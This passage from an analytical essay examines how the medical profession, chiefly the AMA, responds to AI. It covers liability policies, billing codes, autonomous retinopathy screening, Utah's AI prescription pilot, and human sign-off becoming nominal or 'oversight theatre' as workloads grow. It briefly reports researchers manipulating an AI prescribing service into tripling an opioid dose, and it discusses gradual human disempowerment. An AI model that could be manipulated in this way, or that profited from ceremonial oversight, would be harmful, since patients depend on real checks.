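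John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered the viewpoint in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He said that doctors have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not practising medicine, which he called an art that AI tools can augment.

AMA delegates had already turned this position into policy in June. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that they told the AMA to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work with a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician. The tools would also need auditable data on safety and efficacy and would have to comply with liability and documentation rules. The delegates asked for a study of proposals to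 license AI that performs clinical functions, so the AMA hasn't refused to discuss licensing.

Whyte's chest pain example doesn't answer the argument, because Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to cognitive tasks and accept that procedures still need people. Synthesis and discernment are abilities that a better model might acquire. Accountability is the AMA's strongest ground, for the reasons Freidson and Pasquale give, and the JAMA paper concedes that nobody has settled who is liable for an AI's mistakes. But the accountable person may make the result worse, and the AMA doesn't say how much worse a result it would accept.

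The retreat from tasks to responsibilities also fits Abbott's theory, in which professions protect themselves through abstraction. No benchmark can show that a machine has taken over "stewardship". Whyte has not always been so relaxed about tasks. In June he called AI prescription renewals in Utah a "slippery slope" that might lead to diagnostic tests (Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026)). If a diagnostic test alone isn't the practice of medicine, it is hard to see why that slope is so dangerous. His best answer is that a test is harmless when a doctor directs it, but whether a doctor needs to direct it is the point in dispute.

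### AI or nothing

The access argument needs a weaker premise than the JAMA viewpoint. Software can help people who would otherwise go untreated if it does them more good than harm, even if it is no better than a doctor. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician and assistant professor at UCLA, writes in the Los Angeles Times that for most Americans the alternative to AI is no care, rather than a trusted family doctor. He describes patients who can't get refills, a diabetic who hasn't seen a specialist for months, and urinary infections that reach the kidneys because they weren't treated promptly. He says only 1 percent of heart failure patients receive the recommended drugs.

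Zikry has joined Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to widen access to medicine, and discloses this in the article. But he wants independent evidence of safety before a system is deployed, mandatory security testing, a federal minimum standard, and malpractice law adapted to cover harm by AI. He opens with researchers who manipulated an AI prescribing service into tripling an opioid dose.

Another emergency physician sees similar patients and comes to the opposite conclusion. MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem* describes a woman in her sixties who waited four hours one night for blood pressure pills she had taken successfully for five years. It argues that automating the refill gives up on fixing a system that pays doctors to rush. This may be right about the system, but it leaves patients like her waiting until someone reforms primary care.

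A harder problem for the access argument is that the rules are part of the reason some people have no care. Zikry notes that in many countries people can get treatment for cold sores or yeast infections without a prescription, and the United States could allow that without AI. Friedman would have said that the rules contribute to the shortage of doctors too. An insurer or a hospital could also take a system approved for people without a doctor and offer it to patients who have one. The argument justifies using AI where people lack care, provided that somebody monitors whether more people end up without it.

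### Two awkward facts

Doctors have adopted AI faster than almost anyone expected, although the simplest version of the descriptive claim implies that they should resist it. In a March 2026 AMA survey, 81 percent said they use it at work, double the share in 2023 (Southwick (2026), in *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*). Whyte now tells them that they will have to use it, while insisting that it won't replace them (Southwick). Stigler's example of butter and margarine easily explains this. Software that drafts notes lets a doctor see more patients, whereas software that sees the patients competes with the doctor, as margarine does with butter.

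The AMA's policies of June 2026 show the same pattern. The delegates "highly recommended" training for doctors who use AI to write medical records. They want laws requiring audits at least once a year for insurers that use AI to deny claims, and laws requiring a doctor's direction for autonomous clinical tools (Henry). The rules are stricter for AI that overrules or replaces doctors than for AI that assists them. But concern for patients could also explain these policies, since an error is more dangerous when no doctor stands between the software and the patient.

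The self-interest view has more difficulty explaining why members of a profession accept costly limits on themselves. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that stops licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients in their place, and the state's social workers' association supported it, even though therapists could have earned more by delegating. The usual reply is that the law also protects therapists from competition by keeping chatbots out of the therapy business. That reply doesn't explain the refusals over executions, which involved no competitor, though they also involved little income. The evidence from Utah is mixed. Members of its medical licensing board asked the state to suspend AI prescription renewals, although the state's own AI office says handling renewals slows clinics down (Reason). Income from refills can hardly explain their letter, but Whyte's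 slippery slope might, if they feared losing the work that comes next.

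## The view that human responsibility will survive only in name

On the nominal-responsibility view, humans will go on signing off on work, as ethics codes and licensing laws require, while machines, employers and insurers make the decisions. The protective and self-interest views disagree about whether a doctor should have the last word on a scan, but both assume that the doctor who signs the report has made the decision. Responsibility could become nominal without anyone intending it. Professionals could bring this about by taking payment for approving far more work than they can check, and employers, insurers and software firms could impose it on them by setting the pace of work and choosing the tools.

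### Signing for the machine

A professional who approves an AI's output without checking it properly still takes the blame if it is wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who is blamed when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. The term compares this person, who protects the technology by absorbing the blame, to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

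Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a jammed valve let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes.

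A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. According to Elish, the wording has stayed the same for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. AI could likewise take over most of the work of doctors or lawyers without anyone amending their professional codes.

Elish writes about how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in the United States, not about what courts decide. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. So patients might do better under a system in which doctors sign off in name only. The complaint would then be that patients can't question anyone who is in control, and that doctors are punished for other people's choices.

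Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and investigators traced the fault to its software. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press reported the story only after months of inquiries. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed is in a weaker position, because the scan stays on file and an expert witness who already knows where the tumour is can usually point to it.

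Unlike Elish's operators, professionals may also be paid for each approval, which gives their professional societies a reason to describe quick agreement as oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns of "oversight theatre", in which plans and inspection records satisfy a regulator's checklist without changing what the system does. It proposes holding the person in charge morally answerable whether or not they went through the formal steps. That would stop a doctor from using the paperwork as an excuse, but it wouldn't give her more time to look at each scan.

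### Working for someone else

Doctors can also lose control without earning anything from it, because someone else owns the hospital and the software. The sociologist Paul Starr described in *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982) how American doctors rose from a distrusted trade to an exceptionally independent profession. But modern medicine needs hospitals and costly equipment. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Starr wrote that this left doctors "vulnerable to control by whoever supplies the capital".

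For decades the AMA kept corporate owners out and condemned the "corporate practice of medicine" as unethical. It disapproved even of doctor-run groups that paid their doctors a salary. It also opposed Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes created in the mid-1960s, until it became clear that doctors would benefit financially. Those programmes then attracted for-profit companies, since they virtually guaranteed a return on hospitals and clinics. Starr expected that managers who reported to corporate executives would take over more of the critical decisions. If he was right, programmes that doctors came to welcome helped bring in the companies that would employ them.

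The trend in employment has borne him out. Hospitals and companies employed 82.0 percent of US physicians on 1 January 2026, according to the *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions* from the Physicians Advocacy Institute, which also campaigns on doctors' behalf. Becker's ASC's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent* gives the figure for the start of 2018 as 52 percent and notes that the institute's study may count some doctor-owned corporations as corporate owners. The American Medical Association's *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* gives lower figures from a survey. In 2024, 34.5 percent of doctors worked in hospital-owned practices and another 12.2 percent worked directly for hospitals as employees or contractors, up from 23.4 and 5.6 percent in 2012.

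A professional can become an employee without losing control of decisions. The sociologist McKinlay (1988), in *Introduction*, listed seven things that give an occupation power: control over who may enter it, what they learn, how they work, whom they serve, their tools, their premises and their pay. He thought all seven had changed for salaried doctors since about 1900. An employer who buys diagnostic software chooses the tools and can set the workload, even if the profession still decides who gets a licence. That control over entry is enough to guarantee that a licensed doctor signs, but it doesn't determine how she reaches her conclusion.

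Software can also supervise the doctor. Stoeckle's *Reflections on Modern Doctoring* (1988) pointed out that hospitals could use information systems to prescribe the steps in doctors' decisions and check that doctors followed them. In *What Data-Driven Corporate Medicine Has Wrought*, the physician Terrence Holt describes hospital billing software that displayed how long each doctor took to sign off progress notes. "Suddenly we were all working for the machine," a colleague told him.

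Stoeckle also reported that many doctors were seeing more patients per hour because their real incomes were falling, and that this left too little time for good clinical work. Payers had put financial pressure on the doctors, who chose to respond by seeing more patients, so it can be hard to separate outside pressure from doctors' own profit-seeking. He admitted that his evidence was largely anecdotal.

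Software firms have their own reasons to want a human to sign off. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users while providers disclaim responsibility for the harm their products cause. An organization using the product can then rely on a worker's professional judgment instead of asking whether the technology suits the job. A vendor could require radiologists to verify every result and still market the product by promising that they will read more scans.

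Freidson denied that doctors were losing their dominance. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, by Donald Light and Sol Levine, summarizes his argument that even when doctors are subordinates, other doctors manage them or shape how they are managed. But a doctor who becomes a manager has a budget to meet, so this doesn't show that a doctor reading a scan is in control. Navarro (1988), in *Professional Dominance or Proletarianization Neither*, accepted that corporations had taken over much of medicine but thought doctors kept too much influence and skill to count as ordinary wage workers. That was a good reply in 1988, but it is less reassuring if software can supply the skill.

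### Sixty scans or three hundred

Human review can become nominal without any change in the rules. As an illustration, suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to interpret and sign every scan. She works eight hours without a break and reads 60 scans a day, which gives her eight minutes for each. The hospital then installs software that drafts her reports, and her list grows to 300 scans. She still opens every scan and signs every report, but she now has 96 seconds for each.

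Ninety-six seconds may be plenty for a simple X-ray, but for a CT scan with 300 images, she would have to look at about three images a second. If a proper reading takes four minutes, she can do 120 in a day and has no time for the other 180. Disagreeing with the software takes longer than agreeing, because she has to check earlier scans and explain herself. If that takes ten minutes, it uses up the time for six other patients. She therefore has a reason to agree whether or not the software is right.

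She may also lack information if the software shows its conclusion without the evidence, or lack power if a manager questions every override but nobody questions agreement. She may lose some of her skill if she rarely reads a scan unaided. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, distinguishes substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, from ceremonial review, which is only formal sign-off. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that overload and fluent output lead reviewers into ceremonial review. But it says that most independent evaluations of oversight have used simulated conditions, so these warnings don't establish how often this happens in hospitals.

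If the radiologist owns the practice and charges $20 a report, her daily billings rise from $1,200 to $6,000. If she is on a salary, the hospital gets the extra $4,800 and she faces a greater risk of being sued. Either way, each patient gets 96 seconds of her time. Insurers' rapid denials of claims raise the same problem, except that there the person signing is withholding care.

A sensible radiologist would skim the easy scans and spend the time she saved on the hard ones, which might help patients overall. But the software would then be deciding most of the easy cases. If it also sorted her list, it would be deciding which cases were easy.

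### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. The argument runs roughly as follows:

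1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought.
2. Competition will push firms and governments to replace people with AI where AI is better or cheaper.
3. Institutions that depend less on people will drift further from what people want.
4. Drift in one institution will spread to others, since companies can use economic power to influence politics and culture.
5. People could eventually lose, perhaps for good, the ability to command resources or affect outcomes.

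This can happen without any AI seeking power, because it only requires each manager to follow the incentives of the job. The paper focuses on economies, cultures and states, and mentions law and research as areas where similar arguments could apply.

Professional sign-off is a useful test of the third premise because the law makes institutions depend on a human even after a machine can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind competitors that cede control to AI. They list mandatory oversight among the possible remedies, but expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If they are right, professionals should keep signing for some time while reviewing less and less. If professionals are still overruling machines and refusing work years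 after the machines could manage alone, a legal requirement can partly replace economic need in keeping institutions dependent on people.

A hospital that needs a signature still needs a doctor, who can withhold it, as two anesthesiologists did in California. This power weakens as each doctor signs more scans. A hospital with 3,000 scans a day needs 50 radiologists at 60 scans each, but only 10 at 300. If 40 of the 50 refused to work at the faster pace, the other 10 could still clear the list. Refusal would work only if the profession could discipline those 10, and North Carolina's medical board lost that power over doctors who take part in executions.

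The test is limited because professions are a favourable case for human control. Most workers have no licence that makes their consent necessary. If review becomes nominal even among doctors, the outlook for software developers is worse, but success in medicine would be weak evidence about occupations without such protection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The prediction about signatures depends less on this assumption, since a radiologist can run out of time to check the output of ordinary software.

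### Refusals and laws

The best reply to the view that human responsibility will survive only in name is that professions have refused mandates and won laws, as with the refusals over executions and the Illinois law on AI in therapy. Early in the twentieth century, the AMA also campaigned against the advertising of patent medicines, and The New York Review of Books notes that most of the limits it sought later became federal law. Starr stressed that the campaign steered drug buyers towards doctors, while the reviewer replied that people were falling victim to worthless or dangerous remedies. Both can be true, and either way an organized profession used the state to defeat a commercial industry.

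Defenders of the nominal-responsibility view can answer that a law may require a human without requiring enough of the human's time. Even under the AMA's proposed law on autonomous tools, a doctor with 300 scans to sign could claim to be directing the software. The Illinois law is stronger because it bars AI from making the therapeutic decision itself, though a therapist who privately adopts whatever the AI suggests would be hard to catch. A legislature could also limit volume. A cap of 120 scans a day would allow four minutes for each in an eight-hour day, and it would cost radiologists money if they charged by the scan. If a profession campaigned for such a cap, that would be good evidence against the nominal-responsibility view.

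Any such law also needs the state's support. McKinlay and Marceau (2002), in *The End of the Golden Age of Doctoring*, list the loss of the state's partisan support among the reasons for doctors' decline. Professions that won laws in the past may find legislators less helpful now, especially if hospitals and software firms lobby against them.

### What each view predicts

| Disputed point | Protective view | Self-interest view | Nominal-responsibility view |
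|---|---|---|---|
| Does profit change a profession's stance? | Not on its central duties. Members will refuse work that breaches them, even at a cost. | Yes. Members welcome tools that raise their income and resist tools that compete with them. | Yes. Members accept the machine's decisions once they can charge for signing them. |
| Can a profession stop a technology? | Yes, if its members refuse together and the law supports them. | It can delay a better tool while the state protects its monopoly, and clients bear the cost. | It can keep the signature compulsory, but it can't keep the machine from making the decision. |
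| Who controls the decision? | The professional, who can refuse to approve it. | The professional, until the monopoly ends and clients can use the tool directly. | Employers, insurers and software firms, through workloads, payment rules and the choice of tools. |
| Does the human reviewer add anything? | Yes. The reviewer catches errors and answers to the client. | Less as tools improve. A reviewer who overrules a better tool makes results worse. | Little except someone to blame, because the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or power to change the result. |

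## Medicine: who may diagnose, and who is paid when AI does

The American Medical Association writes the ethics code for US doctors and owns the billing codes insurers use to pay them. If income shapes what a profession will accept from AI, the connection should be easiest to see in medicine.

### The "qualified human"

AMA policy H-480.931 calls for a "qualified human" who can intervene at specified points whenever AI influences a clinical decision. The AMA defines a qualified human as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. The physician should step in earlier as the potential for harm grows, and "with few exceptions" a qualified human should be able to override the software. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reproduces the policy alongside a proposal for stricter rules.

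This excludes nurse practitioners, even in states that let them practise independently, and family doctors who order an AI analysis of a retinal photograph they couldn't grade themselves. In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a program could estimate people's age and sex from such photographs, which eye specialists can't do. If a program like that became a medical test, nobody would be qualified to oversee it. A radiologist's licence doesn't show whether she could still read scans unaided after ten years of using software.

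In its 2019 policy H-480.939, the AMA also holds that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis, and that they must accept this liability and insure themselves. Under the policy, a hospital should be liable if it forces doctors to use a system and so prevents them from reducing the risk. Doctors who had no reason to suspect a problem with a tool shouldn't be liable for its performance.

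The AMA's principle is sensible, since a developer can inspect the inside of a neural network and a family doctor can't. But on the protective view, doctors should have authority because they are accountable, and the AMA would move some of that accountability to developers while leaving the authority with doctors. Doctors would still answer for their own carelessness. How much accountability that leaves them with depends on whether a court would consider it careless to agree with a plausible output that turned out to be wrong.

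The AMA's position has covered payment since at least 2019. It supports paying for AI on conditions that include clinical validation, high-quality evidence, compliance with state licensing law and "alignment with clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians". The last condition is hard to defend on patients' behalf, since it rests on what the Susskinds call the AI fallacy. The AMA opposes making doctors bear the cost of AI systems "without sufficient payment", and opposes insurers and hospitals that pay doctors only if they use AI.

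### From a billing code to a fee

American doctors bill for most services with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). A software company or medical society that wants a new code applies to the CPT Editorial Panel, which the American Medical Association (AMA) convenes and which is mostly physicians, with some seats for insurers. The panel can issue a temporary Category III code for a new technology. For a permanent Category I code, the applicant must show published evidence that the service works, any required Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorization, and use by many doctors across the country. The last requirement is contentious enough that the AMA (2026) advertised a town hall meeting on how the panel applies it. Temporary codes usually have no national price, so a company may have to get many doctors using its product before most of them can count on payment.

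A permanent code then needs a value. Another AMA committee, made up mainly of doctors from the specialty societies, surveys physicians about how long a service takes and how hard it is. It recommends a number of "relative value units" for the doctor's work and the practice's expenses, which the federal agency that runs Medicare accepts or changes. Medicare adds a little for malpractice insurance and multiplies the total by a dollar amount, about $33 in 2026, so a service worth 1.5 units pays roughly $50. Software fits this formula badly because it involves no physician time, and Medicare has generally treated software fees as overhead, like rent, instead of as a cost of the particular service.

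Insurers don't have to pay for a service just because it has a billing code with an assigned value. Medicare, or the regional contractors that process its claims, must also decide that the service is reasonable and necessary for the patient. Private insurers make their own coverage decisions and negotiate their own fees.

Suppose a clinic pays a software company $25 for each AI test and spends another $8 on an assistant's time. The clinic loses $33 on every test if no insurer pays, and makes $12 if insurers pay $45. At 500 tests a year, it would lose $16,500 or earn $6,000, before the cost of a camera. Few clinics would keep offering the test at a loss for long, however accurate it was.

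Software that drafts a doctor's notes doesn't need its own billing code, because it pays for itself if the doctor can see another patient in the time saved. Software that works without a doctor usually needs a code, because there is no physician's fee to cover it. The payment system therefore favours AI that assists doctors, even if nobody on the AMA's committees intends this.

### The eye exam that no doctor reads

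The best-known exception is a test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that diabetes causes and that can lead to blindness. People with diabetes need regular eye exams, but many don't get them. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company IDx to offer the exam in ordinary clinics. An assistant photographs both eyes. No doctor looks at the pictures before the software, IDx-DR, returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year.

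Abràmoff and his colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of an expert reading centre. It detected 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those who didn't. In April 2018 the FDA authorized it, the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had allowed in any field of medicine. The company paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had a financial stake in the company, but the comparison with an outside reading centre limits how much these interests could have influenced the result.

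In a group of 1,000 people of whom 240 had the disease, close to the proportion in the trial, the software would catch about 209 cases, miss about 31, and refer about 71 people who did not have the disease. Missing 31 people is bad if the alternative is a specialist's examination, but much better than missing all 240 because none of them saw a specialist. A later randomized trial, ACCESS, gave 164 young people with diabetes either an AI exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. This is strong evidence that AI testing improves access, though it applies only to a narrow test for one disease.

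IDx, later renamed Digital Diagnostics, took out malpractice insurance and accepted liability for its software's performance, as the AMA's 2019 policy requires. The family doctor who orders the test usually can't grade a retina, so the software doesn't meet the standard of a qualified human in the loop and must be one of the AMA's few exceptions.

The CPT panel gave the test its own code, 92229, which took effect in January 2021. Separate codes apply when clinic staff review the same kind of photograph remotely and when a physician interprets it, so the code records who did the reading. Medicare left the price of 92229 to its regional contractors for the first year, then set a national rate of about $45 for 2022. It recalculates its rates every year.

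The code didn't lead to rapid uptake. In a paper in NEJM AI, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large database of insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found only about 15,000 for autonomous diabetic eye exams, though about 38 million Americans have diabetes. The database doesn't hold every claim, and some clinics may have used the test without billing under this code, but that can't explain so large a gap. The same researchers found about 67,000 claims for a program that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, for which Medicare was paying hospitals more than $900. The higher price probably helped, but the heart program can also spare patients an invasive test, and a doctor still interprets the results. An autonomous tool seems to need a code, or nearly so, to be widely used, but a code alone is far from enough.

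Ophthalmologists also had little to lose from this test. Of the 1,000 patients above, the software would refer 280 to a specialist, and many of those patients would not otherwise have gone. In Stigler's terms, the software complements the specialist's work, as bread complements butter. So doctors' tolerance of IDx-DR doesn't show that they would tolerate a program that takes over work they are already paid for.

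### Why radiologists objected

Radiologists face that kind of program. In an appendix to the code set, in force since 2022, the CPT panel sorts AI into three classes according to the work the machine does:

- Assistive software detects something clinically relevant, such as a suspicious spot on a mammogram, without analysing it or drawing a conclusion.
- Augmentative software analyses or measures, for example by calculating the volume of a tumour.
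- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time.

The first two classes require a physician to interpret the output and write a report, so both count as assistive in the broader sense. The panel divides autonomous software into three levels by how hard it is for the doctor to stop. At the lowest level, the software proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and nothing happens until a doctor acts. At the middle level, it starts the process but alerts the doctor, who can override it. At the highest level, it goes ahead unless the doctor takes the initiative to contest it.

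These classes also affect pay. A physician still interprets the results of an assistive or augmentative tool, so the valuation committee has work to price, but an autonomous tool involves no physician interpretation. A radiologist paid per scan would lose the whole fee for any scan that software read alone.

In June 2020, after an FDA workshop on AI in imaging that February, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote jointly to the agency. They argued that it was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without much more rigorous testing and surveillance, and suggested waiting until AI supervised by radiologists was more widely used. In a survey the college ran that year, only about 30 percent of radiologists were using AI, so there was little experience to rely on.

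The radiologists had a good reason to urge waiting, as well as a financial one. IDx-DR answers one question about a standard photograph of a patient already known to have diabetes. A chest X-ray might show pneumonia, a broken rib, a misplaced tube or a tumour that nobody was looking for, and a program that is excellent at detecting pneumonia may not detect the tumour at all. But the case for waiting gets weaker as the task gets narrower. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, obtained European certification for software that reports on chest X-rays it judges normal, with no radiologist involved, and leaves the rest to humans. The variety of possible findings is still a concern with that product, since it must recognize anything abnormal, but a trial could answer that concern. The letter asked for evidence before autonomy and did not rule autonomy out.

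### Who earns from AI

The AMA has mixed financial incentives on AI. It owns the copyright in the CPT code set and charges insurers, hospitals and software firms to use it. In recent years these royalties have brought in several times as much as membership dues. The AMA earns them whether a doctor or a machine reads the scan, which gives it a reason to write codes for AI. It has less reason to welcome AI care that patients buy outside the insurance system, because a company that charges patients a small flat fee doesn't need billing codes. The AMA also founded Health2047, which creates and invests in health start-ups.

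Some doctors have a larger financial stake. Abràmoff made money from a tool that replaces a doctor's reading, and Hashem Zikry, who made the access argument in the Los Angeles Times, works with a company that sells AI-assisted care. These doctors profit from autonomous AI or something near it, while their colleagues might lose by it. Doctors therefore don't share a single financial interest, which is a problem for any theory that explains the profession's policies by one.

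Breast imaging is the clearest case of doctors profiting from AI while a human still signs the report. RadNet, a large chain of American imaging centres, has charged women around $40, which insurers generally don't cover, for an AI-enhanced reading of a screening mammogram. RadNet also owns the business that develops the software. A radiologist reads the mammogram with the AI's help, and if the software still flags a scan that the radiologist has cleared, another radiologist reviews it.

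At the radiological society's meeting in December 2024, researchers reported on some 747,000 women screened over a year at practices offering this programme. About 36 percent paid for it, and their cancer detection rate was 43 percent higher than that of the women who didn't. The researchers attributed about half of the difference to higher-risk women being more likely to pay, and the rest, a 21 percent increase, to the programme. That is a considerable benefit if it holds up, but the women weren't randomly assigned, and part of the benefit may come from the extra human review. The programme was also available only to women who could afford the $40 fee.

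Some radiologists told the FDA to wait on autonomous AI, and some sell AI-assisted readings. These positions are compatible because the AI in the second case only assists the radiologist. Both positions benefit radiologists financially, which is consistent with self-interest but also with a sincere belief that two readers are better than one.

### What the AMA did in 2026

In the AMA's surveys, the share of doctors using AI at work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024 and 81 percent in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), from the health policy organization KFF, reports that roughly half of physicians use OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that answers clinical questions. Most of the early growth was in AI that left the diagnosing to doctors. Between 2023 and 2024, the share using AI to help with diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent, while far more of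 the growth came from notes, billing and summaries of research. These figures don't show that doctors have accepted AI as a colleague, as is often assumed. More recent tools, especially OpenEvidence, may have changed this pattern.

In June the AMA's House of Delegates considered AI that diagnoses or prescribes on its own. The AMA (2026) had listed a resolution called "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence" for one of its committees. Tyroch's version would have had the AMA draft model laws declaring that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The Texas Medical Association had adopted its own policy against AI as an independent diagnostician or prescriber and asked its delegates to take the matter to the national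 meeting (Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

Delegates made arguments about both doctors and patients. According to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, Avani Patel, a delegate from Mississippi, described a program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin level, 11.2, for a measure of long-term blood sugar and diagnosed diabetes. The mistake is alarming, but the story was another delegate's and doesn't indicate how often such errors happen. Leanna Knight, a delegate for doctors in training, said that physicians had "all made huge sacrifices" to get to the bedside, and opposed replacing them even though AI "may one day be more efficient than us". She also warned that poor communities might get algorithms while everyone else got doctors. It is hard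 to say whether her argument about doctors or her argument about patients won votes.

The American Academy of Family Physicians asked for more study instead of a resolution. Its speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, said the academy supports AI whose output a physician can verify. The delegates took a middle position. They called for laws to keep doctors in charge of autonomous tools but only ordered a study of AI licensing, which Tyroch had wanted to forbid. The AMA's press release described AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", a description that would fit IDx-DR poorly.

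In its August framework, the AMA lists five lasting responsibilities and also discusses redistributing clinical work "across physicians, other clinical professionals, patients, and technology". It gives doctors a central role in deciding which responsibilities stay physician-led. Deciding how to divide the work gives them a good deal of power over it, possibly more than doing any one task would.

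A bigger change came on 13 October, when the AMA published nonbinding guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical functions on their own initiative rather than only answer questions. Its central principle, which Kallur quotes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA advises clinics to ask what function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can do so and what happens if it fails, what it may do under what oversight, and who is accountable, and to review the evidence and the oversight regularly.

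The October principle is quite different from the qualified-human rule, which requires that a physician be able to intervene because of their professional status. Under the October principle, a system that performs well could presumably earn more freedom, and Kallur's summary refers to "human or institutional oversight". A hospital's monthly audit of a sample of results might count as institutional oversight even if no doctor saw most patients' results. If the AMA meant that, it accepted in October much of the argument in the August JAMA viewpoint, with the burden of proof on the machine.

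On 29 October the AMA published a liability framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In it, the AMA also criticizes indemnification clauses, in which the buyer of a product promises to cover the seller's legal costs. Such a clause could let a vendor advertise its software as safe while the hospital pays those costs if the software harms a patient.

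On 9 November the House of Delegates went further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws protecting doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. If a defective product harms a patient, the policy places liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor instead of the doctor. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the policy as a call for federal and state legislation.

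There is good reason to protect doctors who disagree with AI. The model in *Explainability matters* suggests that fear of a lawsuit can push a doctor to agree with the software. A hospital that logs every override adds to the pressure. A doctor who can't be sued simply for overruling the software is freer to use her judgment, which is why she is there. But if the software correctly flags a tumour, the doctor dismisses the alert after a few seconds, and the patient dies, a broad legal shield would leave the family without a claim. A narrower law could establish that rejecting AI advice isn't negligent in itself, while letting a court consider whether the doctor had a reason. The most important question about the AMA's policy is whether it seeks the narrow protection or the broad one.

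Also in November, the AMA adopted a policy on the question it had ordered a study of in June. Its article on the policy is titled "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI" (AMA), and its press release draws "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine (AMA). The policy can be reconciled with the October guidance, despite the apparent inconsistency. AI can earn authority to perform a function inside a clinic while humans keep the licence and the right to run the clinic's medical care. This arrangement is convenient for doctors because it keeps AI companies from billing as physicians in their own right. It also benefits patients, since someone answerable to a medical board remains in charge of the clinic.

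### Utah and the licensing proposals

Some state officials and legislators were meanwhile trying arrangements that the AMA opposed. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company testing a product under supervision. It used this power to let Doctronic, a company that offers an AI doctor online, renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. As announced in January 2026, the pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Patients would pay $4 per renewal, and doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software worked alone. A later pilot with Legion Health, a psychiatric company, covers renewals of some drugs for mental illness.

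Doctronic also arranged malpractice insurance for its AI, which met a condition the AMA had set for developers of autonomous systems in 2019, but the AMA opposed the pilot anyway. Seliby Perkins told the delegates in June that refills for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression "are not merely administrative transactions", which is fair, because a refill is a chance to notice that a drug has stopped working or started to do harm. But many doctors approve routine renewals in seconds, so comparing the pilot's error rate with theirs would be more useful than comparing it with a careful review that patients don't get.

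The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025, H.R. 238, would go further than Utah by letting an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the FDA had authorized it for that purpose and the state allowed it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, has written a model state bill for an autonomous AI provider (Tyroch). Neither text would change much by itself, since H.R. 238 depends on states to act and a model bill has no force until a legislature passes it. If they took effect, they would make AI a rival to doctors as a holder of legal authority, which an unlicensed tool can't be because someone with a licence has to deploy it.

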